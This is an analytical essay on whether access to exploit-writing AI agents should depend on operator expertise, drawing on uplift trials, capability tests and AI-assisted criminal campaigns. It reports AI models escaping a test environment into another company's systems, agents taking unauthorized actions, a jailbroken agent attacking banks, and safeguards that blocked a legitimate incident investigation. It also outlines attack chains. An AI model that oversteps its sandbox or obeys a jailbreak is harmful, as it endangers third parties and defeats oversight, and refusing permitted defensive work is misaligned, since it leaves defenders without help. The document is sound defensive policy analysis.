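# Operator expertise as a condition of access to AI agents that can write exploits

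## What an access condition could check about an operator

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal over many steps, planning, using tools, checking the results and trying again. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a government guidance page, describes agentic models as ones that "perceive, reason, plan and act independently to achieve specific goals". Some agents can now carry out computer attacks, including writing the code that breaks in, so their suppliers have to decide who may use them. OpenAI ties wider access to verified identity, and Anthropic's access tiers involve some proof of offensive skill. It remains unsettled whether providers should require users to prove their competence as well as their identity or intentions.

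### The basic terms, with a bakery

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a bakery's website might show each order at a web address that ends in the order number, without checking who is asking. A customer with order 1041 could change the last digit to 2 and see a stranger's name, street and order. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain control, data or access. In this case, it could be a short script that goes through every order number and saves each page.

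If the baker hires someone to try this and report back, the attempt is a penetration test, an attack that the owner permits to find weaknesses. The systems and actions that the permission covers are its scope, which here includes the order pages but not the card company that handles the payments. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability assessment, which usually runs automatically and stops before exploiting the weaknesses it finds.

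Suppose the baker, instead of hiring someone, tells an agent to find out whether customers can see each other's orders. The baker is now an operator, the person or team that gives an agent its task, tools and permissions. Operator competence is the knowledge needed to direct the agent, check its work, foresee its effects and stop it in time. The agent runs even though the baker has none of this knowledge.

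Happe and colleagues argue that three things limited older attack tools. The tools could take only a fixed list of actions, their configuration restricted what they could affect, and only people with some training could use them. When one limit weakened, the others compensated. Metasploit, a widely used kit of ready-made exploits, let many more people carry out attacks, but it held a curated set of exploits and the user chose each target. Agents loosen all three limits at once. A competence condition would try to restore the third by restricting who can use the tool.

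### What agents can do in late 2026

The best current evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with solid defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers did not plant a way in, and that both OpenAI models got in on every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

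AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the result shows, but no model had completed even AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

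AISI also measures how long a task a model can handle. It times human experts on some tasks, estimates how long the others would take them, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the trend by so much that even the longest tasks in the set, which run up to 12 hours, could no longer measure them properly. The method is limited because only six tasks last eight hours or more and few humans have been timed on them. AISI also caps how much text a model may process, which understates its ability.

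Real software is a harder target than a test range. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in an operating-system kernel, the core of the system, and built working exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model rated "Critical" under the company's own risk framework can, given suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step direction.

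Experts built the tests and set up the runs, so none of these results measures what a beginner would get out of the same model. RAND, a research organisation, has run more directly relevant experiments with novice and technical operators.

### Misuse and accident

Harm from an agent is deliberate misuse if the operator intends it and an accident if the operator means well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a related distinction based on who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user does, and in misalignment the AI system does, knowingly acting against its developer's wishes. In a mistake nobody does, because the system does not know that its output will do damage. A well-meaning operator intends neither misalignment nor mistakes, so an access condition for operators can treat both as accidents.

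Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to keep mistakes rare, and they leave mistakes out of their plan. But they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity. An offensive agent could plausibly cause far smaller accidents, such as taking down a hospital network for a day.

The size of an accident depends on the blast radius, which is everything an action can damage or change if it goes wrong, including systems the operator did not mean to touch. Suppose the bakery script requests ten thousand pages in a minute and crashes the server, which also runs a dentist's booking system. A trained tester would have asked about shared hosting first. Happe and colleagues note that even an ordinary network scanner can have catastrophic results when run against the delicate equipment in a power plant.

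Skilled operators can still have accidents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes one that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was running several of its models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports another accident at AISI, where agents took 19 unauthorized actions during tests that involved real outside systems.

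Happe and colleagues write that having a person approve each step is "a safety measure, not a security one", because a criminal can simply approve the attack. A competence requirement has the same limit. Competence can help a well-meaning operator notice the dentist's booking system in time, but testing for it keeps out only the attackers who fail, and those who pass would presumably do more damage.

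### Six things a provider could verify

Access rules often group several checks under words like "trusted" or "vetted". Separating these checks is useful because a person can pass any one of them and fail another.

| What the provider checks | Evidence it could ask for | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, company registration, payment records | Misuse, through deterrence and tracing |
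| Affiliation | Employer's confirmation, work account, contract | Misuse; accidents too, if the employer supervises |
| Authorisation for the target | Owner's signed permission with systems and dates, or proof of controlling the system | Misuse, and accidents outside the scope |
| Purpose | Stated use, compared with what the logs show | Misuse |
| Competence | Examinations, past findings, supervised practical work | Accidents; misuse by unskilled people |
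| Custody of the account | Named users, hardware login keys, access records | Misuse by someone who steals or borrows the account |

The baker passes checks of identity, purpose and authorisation, at least for the bakery's own site, but fails a check of competence. A skilled extortionist passes the competence check and, with a genuine passport, may also pass the identity check. A professional tester whose contract ended last week passes every check except authorisation.

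Authorisation is hard for a provider to check because it applies to a job, not a person. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) says that the client sets the boundary of a paid test. Afterwards the operator must be able to state what was done, to what, under whose authority and with what result. A provider that checked authorisation only at sign-up would therefore learn very little, and would have to check again for every new target. The same paper observes that a report to a client, unlike a captured flag in a hacking contest, is not proof of its own claims. Someone has to be able to tell whether the agent's findings are real, and that ability is a large part of competence in practice.

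Purpose is the easiest of the six to fake when requesting access, since a defender and an attacker can write the same sentence about the same software. Custody deserves more attention than it gets. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the hijacking of other people's agents as a separate category of misuse, and a thief who takes over a verified account gains all the trust that its rightful owner earned. Login controls do not prevent every hijack, because hidden instructions on a web page can make an agent that reads them work for someone else while the rightful owner still controls the account.

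Existing proposals mostly rely on the other five checks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. Operator skill is not among those criteria. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) comes closer with its rule that "the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be", but it applies maturity to organisations, and a mature organisation can have a new operator. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes distribution "gated by measured competence". This could mean the user's competence, but the passage is about staged release, and the phrase fits the agent's competence at least as well.

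### The argument for requiring competence

The case for adding competence to the list rests on four premises:

1. The skill needed to attack used to limit who could attack.
2. Acquiring that skill also taught judgement about consequences.
3. A provider can verify that judgement.
4. Requiring it prevents more harm than it causes by shutting out defenders.

Official forecasts support the first premise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges it highly likely that AI tools will extend intrusion capability to a wider range of state and non-state actors by 2027. Evidence from actual crime is more mixed. Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that AI companies publish and found that attackers used models to speed up familiar work, and rarely for new kinds of attack. They also cite JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model performed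 from start to finish. Skill was never a complete barrier, since Metasploit already let people run exploits they could not have written themselves.

People tend to assume the second premise, which Happe and colleagues call the "capability-ethics gap". They argue that security professionals used to pass through long training that included ethics and contact with a professional community, while someone who gets exploits from a model skips that training and lacks the technical knowledge to assess the output. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. The argument also mixes moral judgement about whether to attack at all with technical judgement about what a command will do to a system. Plenty of skilled criminals learned the craft without acquiring the moral judgement. Long practice probably does teach the technical judgement, though the accidents at OpenAI and AISI suggest that it can fail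 when an agent is acting instead of the expert.

Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Happe and colleagues apply this to security: if agents take over the basic scans and log reading, beginners lose the work that would have made them experts. They would like governments to treat the ability to oversee AI as a separate skill. If they are correct about deskilling, a certificate in manual hacking will be weaker evidence each year that its holder can supervise an agent.

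That bears on the third premise too. It is easy to test whether someone can write an exploit, but much harder to test whether they would foresee that the dentist is on the same server, which matters more for accidents. Agents can also now complete expert-level attack tasks, so an unsupervised test of attack skill may measure the ability of the candidate's AI agent rather than the candidate's own.

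As for the fourth premise, exclusion harms people like the baker, and some experts too. Happe and colleagues report that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face could not use its preferred Anthropic model to investigate because the model's safeguards blocked the work. It turned instead to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Wide access also has benefits. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official named Chichester speaks of "democratizing pentesting" and says that government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find.

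The first premise is mainly about misuse, and the next two are mainly about accidents. Evidence that AI lets unskilled criminals carry out attacks therefore does not show that a skills test would prevent accidents.

### The alternatives

A provider could verify only an operator's identity. This is cheap, works for millions of users and gives access to people without security expertise. The provider also doesn't have to define competence. Happe and colleagues recommend something close to this for models with offensive capabilities. They would keep the weights closed and apply thorough know-your-customer checks, the banking term for verifying who a client is and what the client does. Users who can be traced have a reason to avoid misuse, but tracing does little to prevent accidents or to stop attackers whom no court can reach.

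For preventing accidents, the strongest alternative to checking the operator's expertise is probably constraining the agent's surroundings. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of containment and argues that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming its riskiest tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the evaluations and their environments. A locked-down environment protects other sites on a shared server even if the operator doesn't know what shared hosting is. But a penetration test eventually has to touch a real system, and someone has to set the boundary correctly. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity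 Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a team member watched every session and could end it at once. That safeguard still requires some competence, because the watcher has to recognise trouble.

The remaining option is to leave access open. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* defends releasing such an agent publicly on the grounds that human testers cost too much to work continuously, many defenders cannot get the closed commercial tools, and one more open agent adds little risk when others already exist and are easy to build. The last claim gets stronger as open models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, which would mean that any access condition restricts a given level of capability only briefly. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, and users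 can strip out its safeguards. A few months' delay may also be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix what the agents find.

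## RAND's experiments with novice and technical operators

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran an experiment for AISI with 157 participants to test whether a lack of skill keeps people from attacking. Beginners and better-trained people were given the same targets, half of them were allowed to use AI, and the researchers counted who got in. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI chatbots could enable a less skilled person to complete a whole attack. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to an AI agent, which solved all of them.

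### The trial with chatbots

In a randomised controlled trial, RAND gave half the participants, chosen at random, access to leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them probably comes from access to AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people achieve with AI than without it.

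The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They were grouped into three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. Participants had eight hours. RAND sorted them into skill tiers. The novices had little relevant background, while the "technical" participants included some who had worked or trained in cybersecurity. RAND was mainly interested in attackers below expert level, so the technical tier does not represent professional penetration testers.

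Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or some motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout.

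The models' safeguards also slowed down the people with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

### What an insignificant result permits

Most of the trial's estimates for whole chains were not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference between two groups is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment had no effect. Small groups often differ widely by chance, so a small trial can miss a real effect.

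A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the two tiers were equally large, which would put about 39 people in each tier with AI and 39 without. If 20% of the novices finished the easiest chain unaided and 38% finished it with AI, the gap would be 18 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes no effect at all, and it also includes an effect that would alarm any security team. Comparing the tiers is harder still, because it means subtracting one uncertain gap from another. On similar assumptions, the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would have a margin of nearly 30 points either way. (The completion rates and group sizes here are illustrative, and only the 18 and 5 points are RAND's.)

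So the trial does not show that chatbots were useless to novices or that novices gained more than technical people. The speed figures need the same caution. They also cover only people who finished, and AI may affect who finishes as well as how fast, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

The result on the harder chains is more reliable. Nearly 80 people had AI and eight hours to work, and almost none finished. Whatever the exact uplift was, such a person's chance of succeeding with a 2025 chatbot must have been low.

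*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted partial progress, which lets a study learn more from few people. ("Script kiddie" is slang for a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's code.) Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight small attack tasks, each made up of several steps, some with code that mid-2025 models had written and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, a statistically significant difference (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

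Che and colleagues also analysed the results task by task. They estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. This time the interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the result was not statistically significant. The two analyses agree on the direction of the effect, but eight tasks are probably too few for the second to detect an effect of this size.

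Weaker performers benefited most. Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that improvement may be chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time whatever help they get. Still, the pattern is consistent with RAND's 18 and 5 points, and the gain in both studies, one more step, is modest. Neither study provides evidence that a 2025 chatbot turned beginners into capable attackers.

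### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only to work around hung processes.

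An agent can install tools, run commands and read the output itself, whereas a chatbot relies on a person to run the commands it suggests, copy back the error messages and ask what to do next. A chatbot user who cannot install the right tool, or who leaves out the one line of output that matters, gets stuck however good the model is.

The models in RAND's retest were also newer, though, so RAND changed two things at once. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of the 95 entrants an AI assistant that offered three Claude models. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same three models.

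The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours for under $100, which would have placed it second among the human teams. With Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's participants had used as a chatbot, the same agent scored 4,300 points and would have placed fifth. With the much weaker Haiku 3.5, it scored 1,100. Removing the human operator therefore improved results a great deal even with the same model, but the model limited how well the agent could do. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, which somewhat inflates their scores.

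Together, the RAND studies give good support to the premise that skill used to limit who could attack. In 2025, people without expert skill failed on the harder chains even with a strong chatbot and a full working day. According to Sperisen and colleagues, by April 2026 those chains were within reach of anyone who could install Claude Code. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

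The retest's weak point is that it included no novices. RAND's own researchers typed the prompts and noticed when a process had hung. A beginner might not have noticed, though a chatbot could probably have explained what was wrong. Anthropic describes something closer to a test with non-experts, in which its engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview overnight to find vulnerabilities that allow remote control of a machine, and had a complete working exploit by the next morning. But these engineers worked at an AI company, and Anthropic doesn't report how many overnight runs produced nothing.

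Evidence from real attacks is consistent with these findings. When Anthropic investigated misuse, it found that AI can now carry out the technical steps that follow a break-in for less sophisticated actors. In a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, a low-skilled criminal used AI to make up for missing skill.

The technical participants in the trial also failed on the harder chains. A skills test set at their level would therefore admit people who could not have carried out these attacks before agents arrived but presumably can now. To restore the old barrier against misuse, a provider would have to require near-expert skill, which would also exclude most defenders.

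### Novices and experts directing the same AI

The retest does not show whether a skilled operator gets more out of an agent than an unskilled one. Tang and colleagues have the most relevant data, although their participants worked through an assistant and rated their own security knowledge. Participants who knew a lot about both security and AI scored highest. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge, whereas 91% of those who had experience with AI but knew little about security solved several.

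Skill with AI may not be the substitute for skill in security that this result suggests, because the two overlap in the data. The researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than five has some security experience.

People with little or no AI experience received 91% of the refusals in the contest logs. Refusals therefore already work as a crude filter on operators, but they select for familiarity with AI, which has no obvious connection with good judgement or good intentions.

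Expertise made participants better at directing the assistant but did not make them check its commands. Before the contest, most participants said they would want to understand a command before running it. In practice, they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested, and they typically returned with the output 23 seconds after getting a suggestion. Tang and colleagues saw this even in people with high expertise in both fields.

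*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) is closer to the ideal experiment, though its task was in data science. Twenty professionals with varying expertise used the same agentic tool on the same hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but also produced more invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's work.

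The results of the contest and the assessment may differ because a wrong command in a hacking contest wastes only a few seconds, while an invalid analysis can lose a candidate the job. If so, expertise lets an operator check for mistakes, but whether the operator does so depends on the setting, which an employer or a provider can influence. This explanation is a guess, because one study had only 20 participants and the other 41.

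Contests in which AI was not randomly assigned show larger differences. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 competition with 36 challenges. Overall, the teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. The ratio was 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%. Their speed advantage, however, was greater among the top teams. They were 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved anything and about four times as fast in the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with agents solved 32.

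This resembles RAND's pattern, in which AI helps less skilled operators succeed, but here it also helps skilled teams work faster. The ratio shrinks partly because a team that already solves most challenges cannot triple its score. Teams also chose whether to use an agent. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while only 54 teams did overall. If strong teams adopt agents first, a simple comparison overstates how much the agents helped. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents need skilled people to direct them.

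Expertise has made a visible difference on the hardest targets. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent attacking a hardened version of the Linux kernel, where a human expert had to correct its course at critical steps before the attack worked. GPT-6 Astra has since built working exploits for an operating-system kernel, though experts led those tests. Attackers now need an expert for fewer targets, and that number is still falling.

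### Defenders, live systems and side effects

Neither RAND study had anyone defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues consider this a serious gap, since AI may strengthen defenders as well, and they want future tests to include people or systems that detect and respond to attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that in simulated networks, attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time with no defender and 0% to 55% of the time against AI defenders. A novice with Claude Code would presumably do worse against a defended network than RAND's figures suggest. The experiment did not vary the operator's skill, so it is unknown whether an expert directing the same agent would do better against such a network.

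RAND's targets were also laboratory machines. The best evidence on live systems comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which tested agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. A good agent can therefore find vulnerabilities despite the clutter of a real network, although about 18% of ARTEMIS's submissions were invalid.

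All these studies measure users' performance at one point in time, and their results can quickly become outdated. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift experiments. One complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years of practice, and that safety decisions usually depend on the latter. By the time RAND published its trial in late May 2026, an agent that anyone could buy had already solved the challenges that defeated the trial's participants.

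Both RAND studies measured whether an attack succeeded and how long it took, but not whether the operator foresaw a command's side effects, kept to the permitted systems or stopped in time. This is their biggest omission for the question of access. Their results therefore provide evidence about misuse but almost none about accidents.

In the retest, an AI model unexpectedly found the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target, and used it to save time and money. This matters little in a laboratory, but on a client's network, an agent that builds on an intruder's leftover access could confuse the investigation of the earlier break-in. An operator who did not know to look for this would probably report it as an ordinary finding. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* raises a similar concern about hacking contests, where some entrants seemed to be running AI systems they could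 not fully supervise or predict.

An experiment on accidents would give novices and experts the same agent and a network in which some machines are off limits and others are fragile. It would measure how often each group's agents accessed off-limits machines, how much damage they caused, and how long the operators took to notice. If the experts did no better, requiring expertise for access would do little to protect against accidents.

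## A low-skilled criminal's FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. FortiGate is a common make.) AWS rated the operator's skill as low to medium, and thought that an attack on this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team.

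### How the campaign worked

Some FortiGate owners had left the device's administrator login page open to the internet, with a weak or reused password and no two-factor authentication. The operator scanned for these pages and tried common passwords, which took no exploit code. AWS saw no use of any flaw in FortiGate's software.

Each firewall stored a configuration file containing a plan of the network behind it and recoverable passwords for remote access. The operator sorted these files with AI-written scripts and used the passwords to enter the internal networks. In several organisations the operator then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages staff accounts, and copied its password database. The operator next targeted the backup servers. Criminals often attack a company's backups before encrypting its files for ransom, so AWS suspects that the operator was preparing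 for ransomware, though it doesn't report that any followed.

The operator used AI throughout the campaign. One service wrote the tools and the attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates. A second helped when the operator got stuck inside a network. Once, the operator gave an AI service the full internal layout of a company under attack, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining machines.

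AWS did not name the AI services the operator used. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that the operator's server held prompts and outputs from Anthropic's Claude, and logs of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* adds that the operation processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries in one batch, and that a settings file let the agent take some actions without further approval.

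### What the operator still could not do

The operator mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. In their notes, the operator repeatedly wrote that the owner had patched the software, the necessary connection was closed, or the vulnerability did not exist in that version. AWS found that the AI's commands were technically accurate, but that the operator struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The operator could not compile a custom exploit, work out why an attempt had failed or think of another way in.

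These failures protected individual organisations but did little to slow the campaign, because the operator moved on to easier targets. RAND's participants had a fixed set of challenges, so they could not do that. Such a trial probably understates what a low-skilled criminal can do, since a criminal with thousands of possible victims needs to breach only the badly defended ones.

The operator left attack plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could access, which let AWS reconstruct the campaign.

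AWS inferred the operator's skill level from the recovered files, and nobody tested or interviewed the operator. The repeated inability to debug is stronger evidence of low skill than the clumsy code or the failures against patched systems. Comments that only repeat the names of functions are typical of AI-written code, whoever asked for it, and experts fail against patched systems too. The open server may show carelessness more than ignorance, because capable criminals make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, yet exposed the address of a server used in the operation.

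AWS could study this operator closely because the server was open. An equally unskilled criminal who locked their server might never appear in a report, so the known cases probably make low-skilled AI users look more careless than they are.

### Which of those limits remain

Better agents have removed much of the difficulty of debugging and adapting. Since the campaign ended, models have begun to complete AISI's earlier simulation of a 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. RAND's 2026 retest is consistent with these results.

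Criminals have made similar progress with weaker models. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, who attacked European parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites, and the hacktivist breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The FortiGate operator could do nothing like this. Anthropic presents the case as AI closing the gap between "low-level" hacktivists and well-resourced groups, but it gives little evidence of what this person could do without AI.

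A campaign that the security firm SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost is better evidence about beginners. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports that the operator typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French over nine days. The operator had bypassed the agent's safeguards, and the agent wrote the scanners, exploits and data-theft scripts and attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. The operator then left every prompt and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server. Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) describes another beginner who breached 14 companies and also left large gaps in his work.

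Carelessness still limits beginners when the other limits no longer do, presumably because they don't think to have the agent protect their own server. This helps investigators, but only after the data has been stolen.

Hardening a system still offers some protection. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a freely available attack tool that people with minimal computer skills can use. The tool combines an AI model with software for finding and breaking into targets. The FBI found that some attacks with it took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining high-level access. But two security specialists told ABC News that the tool exploits familiar weaknesses, faster and against more targets. The most capable models could weaken the protection that hardening offers, since they can find new vulnerabilities in patched software. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on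 its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, in the period to August 2026, though it can count only the misuse it detects.

### Would a competence condition have stopped them?

A rule that only competent people may use AI to write exploits would have changed little in the FortiGate campaign. The operator got in without exploit code, and later attempts to use exploits mostly failed. AI mainly contributed planning and many ordinary scripts for sorting files, opening large numbers of connections and mapping networks. Many administrators who need similar scripts every week would fail a hacking test. To stop this operator with such a test, a provider would have had to require it for all of this planning and scripting. The test would also have had to be fairly hard, because the operator could already run standard attack tools.

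A competence test would exclude someone like the BabidiGhost operator, but it would let in someone like the alleged ringleader in a Seoul criminal case. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police accuse seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information and internal records from more than 90 organisations and demanding a total of 360 million won from 38 of them. According to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, the alleged ringleader studied arts and sports and says he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs. But he also carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, which is the kind of experience a competence test would look for.

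Police also allege that one operator broke into about 30 organisations in a year using a conventional vulnerability scanner. After he adopted an AI coding agent and Artex, the tool that ABC News describes, he allegedly broke into 60 in 44 days, about 16 times the earlier rate. Practice and accomplices may explain part of the increase, but this rough comparison still suggests that agents greatly help criminals who already have skill, and a competence condition would give those people access.

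Other evidence of competence is no better an indicator of intent. A provider might accept a record of bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. But Anthropic reports that one of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had infiltrated and extorted.

### Would identity checks or monitoring have done better?

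AWS does not report what the AI companies knew about their customer. A passport check might have deterred someone this careless, or at least given the police a name, though the name would help only if the operator lived where they could act on it.

Determined attackers also find ways around account checks. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI account, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a public script that reportedly registers premium AI accounts automatically and completes the text-message check. The groups Google caught trying such methods had links to China and were not beginners, but anyone can download the script. Passport checks are harder to defeat than text-message checks, but Anthropic found one criminal who sent victims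 to a fake verification page, relayed their genuine identity checks to the real service and took over the verified session. A competence certificate tied to an account would have the same weakness.

Misuse monitoring examines what the operator does with the model, and the FortiGate campaign produced plenty of evidence to examine. For example, the operator submitted a victim's network layout together with its passwords. A penetration tester might have good reasons to submit the same details about a client, but is very unlikely to have permission to enter hundreds of organisations in 55 countries within six weeks.

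Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide some evidence in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that behaviour is a better guide to risk than skill. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. An account holder's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The strongest marker of high risk was asking for help with lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The FortiGate operator asked for this kind of help.

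The score measures Anthropic's concern, though, not the harm that followed. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and banned, so the weak correlation may not hold among users in general. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

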